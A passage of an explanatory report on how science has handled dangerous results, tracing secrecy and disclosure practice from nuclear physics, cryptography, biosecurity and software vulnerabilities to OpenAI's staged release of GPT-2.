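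The Act immediately ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, so Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Some of the people who ran the system also had doubts. Manley (1950), a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reported that a committee on declassification did not believe concealing scientific information could contribute to American security in the long term.

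The government first tested the born-secret rule against a publisher in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, had worked out the general principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that the secrecy mainly prevented public debate. When *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to print his article, the government sued. It argued that Morland's combination of the information was restricted data even if each piece was public.

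In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, forbade publication. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let anyone build one at home. He considered wrongly allowing publication a worse mistake than wrongly restricting the press.

While the magazine appealed, similar information turned up in public. A researcher found a more detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it after declassifying it by mistake. *Born Secret*, a book by people involved in the case, reproduces conceptual diagrams of the hydrogen bomb from two encyclopedias, one of them for students. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by an amateur, Charles Hansen, that set out much the same ideas as the article. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published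 the article that November.

The government's lawsuit delayed Morland's article by about six months, but it also publicly confirmed that he was roughly right. The appeal court never ruled, so nobody knows whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when applied to a private citizen's own work. Five countries had already tested hydrogen bombs, and there is no public evidence that the article helped a sixth. Countries that want a nuclear weapon also need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are far harder to get than published information. The Atomic Energy Act probably does more good by keeping detailed engineering inside the laboratories than by suppressing general principles that an outsider can work out.

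### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, needs no rare materials. Until the 1970s the American government did most of the country's advanced work in secret, through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Then academics began publishing, and in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a line that others can listen to.

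*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how the pressure on academics began soon afterwards. In 1977 an NSA employee, giving only his home address, warned the organisers of a symposium that they and their speakers might face prosecution under arms export law. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' backing. The NSA's director denied any attempt at suppression, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own.

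The Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The office gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. It withdrew the order after a public outcry. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, that publishing the likely results of two proposed projects would harm national security.

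The NSA had reason to worry that foreign governments might adopt codes it couldn't break, or learn that their existing ones were weak. The agency also expected equipment it was designing to stay in use until 2030, so a theoretical advance could undermine machines it could not quickly replace. But banks and businesses were starting to depend on electronic communication and needed good encryption to protect it.

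According to the Encryption Compendium, an online guide to writing on encryption policy, the NSA sought a law to limit publication but got only a voluntary review scheme. In 1980 the American Council on Education, a university association, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's top lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. Under its proposal, authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would suggest cuts or delays and explain them as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could ask a five-person committee for a second opinion. Authors did not have to take part or accept the advice.

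Davida, a member, dissented. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge of real systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. Among outside critics, the Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* (1981) observed that any competent mathematician in the relevant fields could do this sort of work.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under a voluntary scheme. It saw a security problem in only two, and it resolved both with the authors. This placed little burden on researchers, but it also suggests that the scheme wasn't preventing very much. The NSA worried most about missing a "blockbuster" paper, and a voluntary scheme offers no protection if the author declines to submit it.

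*Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article that called for legislation, soon described the scheme as a failure. The scheme had depended on the field being small, with a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and fewer than 100 papers a year. As companies and foreign universities moved in, fewer authors had any reason to ask the NSA's permission. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle and agreed not to publish it when the NSA objected, but a reviewer gave the paper to a programmer, who posted it on the internet.

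Secrecy inside governments did not last much longer. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography and told nobody outside the intelligence services. Academics rediscovered the ideas within a few years, and the British mathematicians received no public credit until 1997.

### Bernstein and the right to publish code

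The NSA could still use export law, which classed encryption as a munition. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that this law could apply to a scientific talk inside the United States, because the speaker might be "exporting" technical data if foreigners could attend.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper about it. The State Department told him he would need a licence, as an arms dealer would. He sued in 1995. By then, officials had let a textbook by Bruce Schneier leave the country freely but required a licence to export a floppy disk containing the same code.

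The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held that source code is speech, because people use it to communicate ideas, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed, two to one. The court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but in January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules to let people put encryption source code online if they notified the government. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling, so it is weaker support for the view that Americans may publish any code they like than people sometimes suggest.

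Export controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption during the 1990s, since companies sold deliberately weakened versions abroad. The resulting security risk outlasted the controls. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened encryption, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

### The four Corson conditions

By 1982 some officials wanted tighter control of unclassified research in general, because the Soviet Union was acquiring so much American technology. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), confirmed that the losses were serious but attributed very little of the loss to universities. Nobody could show the panel a documented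 case in which open scientific communication had directly caused the loss of technology critical to national security. The Soviet Union gained more through espionage, legal purchases and illegal trade.

The panel was more worried about know-how, the practical knowledge needed to make something work, which people learn by spending months in a laboratory and rarely pick up from a paper. It also warned that restrictions would drive good researchers away from the fields that mattered most to the military. It called the alternative "security by accomplishment", meaning the country would be safer staying ahead than hiding what it knew.

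The National Academies panel recommended no restrictions at all on university research unless the technology met every one of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and basic science turns into applications quickly.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and the research involves production techniques.
- Getting it would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
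- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it guards it equally well.

The government could consider classifying work it funded if the work would clearly lead to military products soon. For the few remaining cases that met all four conditions, the panel would accept two restrictions. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from working directly on a project, and it could have 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, though the university would keep the right to publish. The panel also wanted the government to regularly count the restrictions it imposed. It doubted that other fields could copy the cryptographers' scheme, since few have such a small literature or a single agency that understands it so well.

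The last condition is the hardest to meet. Szilard's 1939 plan would have failed it, because Joliot had the same results and did not intend to hide them. The general principle of the hydrogen bomb would have failed it by 1979, and most academic cryptography would too. The panel designed the conditions for a single adversary with a large army, so they might not restrict a result that could help a small group commit mass murder without giving any state a military advantage.

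### Classify it or leave it alone

In December 1982 a White House study directive, also titled *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), ordered a review to produce a policy for protecting "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. The policy the Reagan administration eventually adopted was much friendlier to scientists. NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), states that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted."

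Fundamental research here means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control over such work at a university or laboratory with federal funding, the government must classify it. Agencies should decide whether to do so before they award the money and check again periodically. They may not restrict how researchers carry out or report unclassified work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

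NSDD-189 gave researchers a fairly clear rule. An agency could still classify a project after it had started, but an official could not hold back an unclassified paper just by calling it sensitive. However, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the time that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The directive's wording on statutes leaves room for one, since export control laws are statutes. The directive also excludes proprietary research and industrial development, so it does not protect a company's work on a frontier model.

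The law firm briefing *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (Mayer Brown, 2026) says the directive is still in force. Export rules follow the same idea, exempting technology that arises from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. A university that lets a sponsor veto publication can therefore lose the exemption.

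The effect of NSDD-189 is hard to measure because nobody can count the papers that officials would otherwise have suppressed. Its main premise, that open research makes the country stronger, has lost support in Washington as worries about China have grown. Since 2021 the government has asked universities for much more information about foreign money and collaborators. A White House strategy published in August 2026 calls for automated security vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). These measures mostly concern who does the research, and leave scientists free to publish the results. That is at least consistent with the Corson panel's view that people can learn more in a laboratory than from its papers, although the panel wanted to restrict foreign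 researchers only in a few narrow fields.

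## How do biology and computer security treat dangerous results?

Physicists and cryptographers mostly worried about what a hostile government could learn from a paper. In 1975, when biologists first agreed to limit their own work, they were worried about laboratory accidents and did not restrict publication.

### Asilomar restricted experiments

By the early 1970s scientists could make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. A researcher could, for example, put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium related to those in the human gut, and nobody knew what would happen if the modified bacterium escaped the lab. In 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists worldwide to postpone the experiments that worried it most. It also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California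 the following February.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records the participants' agreement that precautions should match the estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as controlled air flow and restricted entry. Others were biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being.

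These rules became the model for NIH's safety guidelines, as the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* notes. NIH issued them in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, when the feared accidents didn't happen. The guidelines still apply in amended form, though NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, which made openness easy. If the only danger is a microbe escaping, publishing a description of the experiment hurts nobody and may help the next laboratory to be careful. There is a case for withholding the description when somebody might use it to cause harm deliberately.

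In 2001, Australian researchers published an experiment that had produced a strain of mousepox able to overcome vaccination. Some people feared that terrorists would try something similar with smallpox, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Later that year, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The US government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise it on research that others could misuse.

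### The bird flu papers

The board's hardest case came in autumn 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Two NIH-funded teams had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin his to *Nature*.

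In December 2011 NSABB recommended publishing the two papers without key details that somebody could use to create and release a highly dangerous virus. The advice wasn't binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The plan was to give the missing details privately to scientists and health officials who needed them.

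Fouchier and Kawaoka criticised the request but complied. In January 2012 they and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind while governments discussed what to do. The pause lasted about a year.

The advice then began to change. In February, a panel convened by the World Health Organization supported full publication, the medical news site MDedge reported. NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further review and revision.

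The board had learned more about the science since December. NIH said its members had considered clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on how the disease spreads and relevant security information. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said he thought his team had persuaded the board by explaining how little the viruses already circulating would have to change. If such a virus might arise naturally anyway, the people monitoring for it needed to know what to look for.

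Redacting the papers would also have brought them under American export controls, and CTV News reported that this would have made it impossible to share the missing details with the foreign scientists who needed them. One member said the board would have preferred to keep to its original advice. Some members may therefore have voted to publish only because the alternative was to share the details with almost nobody, which makes the reversal weaker evidence for openness than it appears from the votes.

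The Dutch government also held that Fouchier needed a licence under European law to send his manuscript to an American journal, because doing so would export technology relevant to biological weapons. He threatened to publish without one, then applied under protest, and the government granted it in late April. Kawaoka's paper came out in *Nature* on 2 May 2012 and Fouchier's in *Science* on 21 June.

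Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether its virologist Ron Fouchier had needed permission to publish his bird flu research. In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled that he had, reading the exemption for basic scientific research narrowly. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds and left the main question open. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity could only advise journals and authors, while a Dutch export official could apparently have made publication a crime by refusing permission.

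The December advice delayed Kawaoka's paper by more than four months and Fouchier's by six. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either paper, and it is hard to show that publishing them protected anyone. GAO interviewed eight experts about the wider category of research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Seven said it had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments.

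The board also took up the problem only after the altered viruses existed and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011. Real control over a dangerous result requires deciding how to handle it before the experiment.

### How American policy on dual-use research works

On 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second meeting, the U.S. government issued its first general policy on dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research that people could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required federal agencies to regularly review the work they funded or conducted on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. A second policy, in 2014, required universities to review such work themselves.

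Later that year the government also paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. It ended the pause in 2017, after requiring a special review before research on enhanced pandemic pathogens could be funded. Scientists therefore had to work out which of several overlapping policies applied to them. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, a review of these policies, found ambiguities in all of them.

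In May 2024 the U.S. government tried to merge its oversight policies for dangerous biological research. The new *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* created two categories. Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight* explains that work could fall into the first only if it used a listed agent and was reasonably likely to lead to a listed outcome. The second covered pathogens that a scientist might make more capable of causing a pandemic. The agency funding the work had to oversee it in both categories.

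The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that paused funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which alters a pathogen or toxin in ways that make it more dangerous. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. According to NIH's *White House Issues Executive Order on Improving the Safety and Security*, the order superseded the agency's planned rollout of the 2024 policy. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set out how the agency would terminate or suspend the affected work.

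On 20 July, after more than fourteen months, the U.S. government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It drops the list of agents and covers research on any biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and bringing back an extinct one. The government will not fund such research. It may fund work that might lead to one of those outcomes, but only after several people have reviewed it.

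| Stage | Who reviews the work | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | The lead scientist, with a committee of at least five experts at the institution if there is any doubt | State in writing whether the work falls under the policy; analyse its risks and benefits |
| Before funding | The agency and a single independent review body for the whole government | The body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days; the agency decides |
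| During the work | The lead scientist, and the institution's committee at least once a year | Stop the work if the danger grows; report prohibited research within 24 hours |
| After a breach | The funding agency | Withdraw grants; bar scientists or institutions from life-science funding for up to five years |

The independent body's main task is to make sure that a proposal is not the prohibited kind of research, and scientists must redesign their experiments to stay within the rules. The body therefore has much less room than earlier reviewers to decide that a dangerous experiment is worth doing, although the policy says reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits. The government would almost certainly refuse to fund the ferret experiments today.

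The policy devotes only a few lines to publication. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and any limits on information that came with the grant. Editors "could consider" a stricter review. A grant's safety plan can require scientists to tell a journal about the risks before submitting a paper, which gives the funder some influence over what they publish. But ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's official summary, states that the policy is not meant to stop researchers from publishing.

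A policy that doesn't list specific pathogens can cover ones nobody anticipated, but scientists have to guess what it covers. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow. The policy also has little power over privately funded work. Institutions that receive federal funding must report privately funded research that might be dangerous, but those without it are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar reviews, and officials acknowledge that a complete ban would need new legislation.

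The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research mostly exempts work done purely on computers, even if it produces designs for new organisms. The rules apply when somebody proposes to make one. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), officials will monitor the use of AI in hazardous biology, but the policy does not call for a ban.

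As of December 2026, the new policy has replaced the 2024 one and its three predecessors, but the system for running it is unfinished. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements. Agencies had until 17 November to publish guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes with entries as late as 16 November, still told institutions to watch for that guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.

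Outsiders may eventually learn more about these decisions than they did under the old system. GAO found that the health department told only other federal bodies how many higher-risk projects it supported and what precautions applied. The new review body must name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations, with sensitive details removed.

### Mirror life

Scientists can also agree not to do something before anyone knows how. In December 2024, 38 of them published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, arguing that nobody should create mirror bacteria.

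Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it. The scientists thought it could spread widely and cause lethal infections in many species. They wanted funders to refuse support unless compelling evidence emerged that such organisms would be safe.

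The scientists thought that making a mirror cell was probably at least a decade away, which made restraint relatively easy. There was no finished paper to suppress, and no patients would lose a treatment. The scientists also saw no need to stop useful work on individual mirror molecules, some of which may make good drugs. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, though, so they did have something to give up.

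The scientists published their full reasoning in a technical report of about 300 pages. A warning like this can give someone a harmful idea, but they could hardly have persuaded the world's biologists to avoid an experiment without telling them why. Like the Asilomar participants, they asked for limits on an experiment and let people discuss it freely. The American government has since accepted part of their case, and its 2026 policy bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. There is still no way to enforce the request in a private laboratory or a country that disagrees.

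### Letting some people see the details

In 2012 NSABB wanted the conclusions published and the details shared only with people who needed them, but nobody had a system for sharing them that way. *Science* published a paper under such a system in October 2025.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins in ways that some of this software missed. They worked confidentially with suppliers and screening companies to improve the software before publishing, though even the improved software did not catch everything.

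Anyone can read the article. For the more sensitive data and code, a researcher must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an account from the company where several of the study's authors work, describes how the system runs:

- Applicants give their identity, their affiliation and the reason they want the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they have a legitimate use for it.
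- The material is in tiers according to how much harm it could do, so approval for one tier does not bring access to the rest.
- Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on.
- IBBIS can release material to everyone once it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

Having a committee decide who may see withheld data is better than relying on an author's promise to supply it "on reasonable request", which scientists often break. Somebody other than the author makes the decision, and there is a way for the secrecy to end. But the committee may turn away a critic with an unusual background, and an approved scientist could leak the files. Whether the system works will depend partly on how many applicants the committee refuses and why, and outsiders can't easily check its reasons without seeing the material.

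Other researchers want to do this for whole classes of data. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, has argued for controlling access to the very large datasets that scientists will generate to train biological AI models. If anyone can download the data, a developer achieves little by leaving it out of one model, because somebody else can train another model on it. She considers it an open question whether the controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or other data too.

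Two proposals followed in early 2026. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, proposed five levels for biological data, similar to the biosafety levels that laboratories use for microbes. Nearly all data would remain open at the lowest level, and the strictest controls would apply to a small amount of data that could teach a model what makes a virus more dangerous to people. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would also grade the AI tools themselves. Its example is software that predicts how deadly or transmissible an emerging virus is, which could help to design either a vaccine or a worse virus. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats the two proposals as complementary.

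Both are still proposals, and neither can do much about sequences that scientists have already put online. Biologists have some practice with graded access, since they keep many patients' genetic records in databases that only approved researchers can use. But those controls protect the patients' privacy, and a committee deciding whether data could help make a weapon would need quite different expertise.

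### Why computer security gives secrecy a deadline

Software makers have a big advantage over virologists because they can often remove a danger once they know about it. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company or volunteers who can fix it, and publishes after an agreed delay. The fix is usually a patch, a small update that users install.

The best-known time limits are quite short:

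- CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such reports since 1988, normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists.
- Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If they fix the flaw in time, it usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, it gives the vendor only seven days.
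- The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, allows 120 days.

Computer security adopted these deadlines after trying the alternatives. In the early 1990s, researchers often reported flaws privately to vendors, who ignored them for months or years. Some researchers lost patience and began posting full details immediately on public mailing lists. This got the vendors' attention, but it also gave attackers working instructions before anyone could install a fix. As a compromise, deadlines give vendors time to write a patch but don't let them keep the flaw secret forever.

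There is some evidence that the threat of disclosure gets vendors to fix flaws. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang found in 2010 that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Users need to know about a flaw so that they can install the patch, or switch off the affected feature if no patch exists yet. Disclosure also helps other programmers avoid the same mistake.

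Keeping a flaw secret indefinitely is less attractive because other people sometimes find the same flaw. A 2017 study by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris suggested that others independently find roughly 15 to 20% of flaws within a year. In the same year, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND put the figure at about 6% for a private stockpile of flaws. Both studies are older than the AI systems that now search code for flaws, and those systems have probably made rediscovery more common.

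Secrets can also be stolen. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years without telling the company. It warned Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the agency's attack tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, mostly to computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch. The program locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals.

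Even a carefully managed secret may not last long. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. He quietly arranged for the main software makers to release patches on the same day, 8 July, and asked everyone not to speculate about the details for a month. Within two weeks another researcher guessed the flaw, and a security company that knew the answer accidentally confirmed it online. But the patches were already out, and the secrecy had only needed to last until their release.

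Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that there was little evidence that finding and publishing software flaws left noticeably fewer for attackers to discover. If programs contain a nearly endless supply of flaws, publishing each one temporarily endangers users who are slow to patch and has little benefit. This is a decent argument against looking for obscure flaws, but anyone who finds one still has to decide whether to tell the vendor and how long to wait before publishing.

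### How long should the delay be?

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu model a public body, such as CERT/CC, that chooses how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor that then chooses when to release a patch.

A simplified version shows the reasoning. Let *T* be the length of the secret period and *P* the time the vendor takes to patch. A faster patch costs the vendor more to develop, so its development cost *C* falls as *P* gets longer. Customers' losses *L* rise as *P* gets longer, because attackers may find the flaw themselves. The losses rise faster still if the secret period ends first, since every attacker then knows about it. Society as a whole would want to minimise

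*C*(*P*) + *L*(*P*, *T*),

but the vendor minimises

*C*(*P*) + *kL*(*P*, *T*),

where *k* is the share of its customers' losses that the vendor ends up bearing, for example through lost sales. This share is normally less than 1, so a vendor left to itself will patch too late.

A shorter secret period makes lateness more expensive for the vendor and pushes it to hurry. But it also increases the chance that customers will face attacks with no patch available. The public body should shorten the period until these effects balance, which happens when

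The loss that an extra day of secrecy prevents equals (1 − *k*) times the customers' loss per day of patching delay, times the extra patching delay per extra day of secrecy.

Suppose each day without a patch costs customers $50,000, and the vendor bears 40% of that. An extra day of secrecy delays the patch by half a day and prevents $10,000 of attacks. The delay adds $15,000 in losses that the vendor does not bear (0.6 × $50,000 × 0.5). This is more than the $10,000 saved, so the secret period is too long. If the vendor bore all its customers' losses, the $15,000 would fall to zero, and there would be no reason to threaten the vendor with a deadline.

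Arora, Telang and Xu also found that more time doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, the best period of secrecy gets shorter, although the users who can't may end up worse off. The model shows why a deadline should depend on how quickly the vendor can respond and how much it already cares about its customers, but it can't be used to calculate a number like 45 or 90 days because nobody knows the relevant costs for a typical flaw.

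The model depends on somebody being able to fix the problem, which is harder when the flaw is in hardware. In 2012 researchers at Birmingham and Nijmegen told a chip maker about a weakness in the electronic keys of many cars. Carmakers could not repair millions of cars with a download. In 2013, shortly before the researchers were due to publish, Volkswagen obtained an injunction from the English High Court. The paper came out in 2015, with one sentence removed.

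### Where the two fields differ

| | Biology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|
| What people withhold | Mostly nothing after publication, since the main controls fall on experiments; occasionally methods, data or code | Details of a flaw, and especially working attack code |
| From whom | Everyone outside an approved group | Everyone except the finder, the vendor and sometimes a coordinator |
| For how long | No standard period; about four to six months for the H5N1 papers, and until IBBIS decides otherwise for the *Science* data | Usually 45 to 120 days, and less if attacks have begun |
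| Who reviews it | The scientist, the institution, the funder and an independent body; for tiered data, an expert committee | Usually nobody beyond the finder and the vendor, though a coordinator may settle the date |

Biologists do most of their review before an experiment because they have few good options afterwards. A vaccine for a new flu virus takes months at best, and many people will refuse it or never be offered it. Security researchers can look for flaws without permission, where the law allows it, because the flaws already exist and finding them gives the vendor a chance to fix them. The H5N1 researchers made a similar argument about mutations that might arise in nature, but they also created viruses that had not existed before.

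This difference also explains why security researchers can manage with so little outside review. A deadline limits the damage from a bad decision to keep something secret, because the decision expires. Biology has no such deadline, so it matters much more who sits on the committee and whether anyone can appeal.

Biology and computer security differ less when their remedies are similar. Volkswagen kept a paper out of print for two years because it could not easily fix its cars. Before publishing, Wittmann and colleagues could give software makers time to improve their screening, as a security researcher would. Even then, they withheld the most sensitive material because the improved software missed some of the redesigned proteins and not every DNA supplier checks its orders.

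## What happened when AI developers held back their own work?

By 2019, biologists had debated dangerous experiments for more than forty years and security researchers had deadlines for disclosing vulnerabilities, but AI researchers had no similar tradition. They usually put their papers, code and trained models online as soon as they could, because colleagues expected it and publications helped them get jobs. In February 2019, OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that had started as a non-profit, announced a new language model but withheld most of it.

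*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, is the fullest account of what followed. It draws on 42 interviews with people in the field, many of whom appear under pseudonyms. Shevlane studied three attempts to share AI research more cautiously: the gradual release of GPT-2, the hosted interface to GPT-3, and the ethics statements that AI conferences began to require in 2020.

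### GPT-2

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. If a user typed a few lines, the model could continue in the same style for several paragraphs. OpenAI showcased the model's news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which featured a biologist from the University of La Paz. Getting a good result often took several tries, but earlier models had written much less coherently.

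OpenAI said it feared that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples included fake news, emails that impersonated real people, and automated abuse on social media. It therefore published a paper and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, but withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

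The staff had other motives too. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered sitting in an airport generating fake stories about Brexit and realising how good the model had become. But Cameron called the decision partly symbolic, because researchers who didn't change their publishing habits while the danger still seemed like a joke wouldn't be ready when it was real. OpenAI also noticed that Google was getting close to similar results and would probably publish them in the usual way, so it wanted to speak first.

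OpenAI did not originally promise to release the rest. In May it began describing the plan as a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions over time while watching how people used the smaller ones.

| Date in 2019 | What OpenAI released | What outsiders published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | The version with 124 million weights | |
| May | 355 million | Smaller versions of Grover, a similar model that specialises in fake news, with its training code |
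| August | 774 million | A copy roughly equal to the largest GPT-2, by two students |
| September | Nothing | The largest Grover, and CTRL, a slightly bigger model from the software company Salesforce |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion, the largest | |

The largest weights came out 264 days after the announcement, and by then anyone who wanted something similar could already download it.

### The plan needed everybody else to wait

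A staged release delays misuse only until someone else publishes an equivalent model. OpenAI had described its method, the training text came from public web pages, and Shevlane puts the computing cost at roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which many groups could afford. AI research also had no central editor like the one who handled most of the important American physics papers in 1940. The papers accepted at a single AI conference in 2020 came from almost 500 organisations.

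The Grover team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, built its model in about two months. In the team's tests, people found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team followed OpenAI in holding back its largest model at first, but shared it with researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, looked applicants up on Google. Unlike OpenAI, he thought withholding such a model was more dangerous than sharing it, because researchers needed one to build detectors for fake text.

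Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, spent a couple of hundred hours building his own copy of GPT-2. In June he announced that he would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, called him and explained how governments already used disinformation, but this only half convinced him. Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on how to build very advanced AI safely. The researcher admitted that GPT-2 probably wouldn't do much harm, but argued that a laboratory might one day build something dangerous and want time to think, and that it would help if other researchers were used to giving it that time. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his model private, though it later turned out to perform much worse than he had thought.

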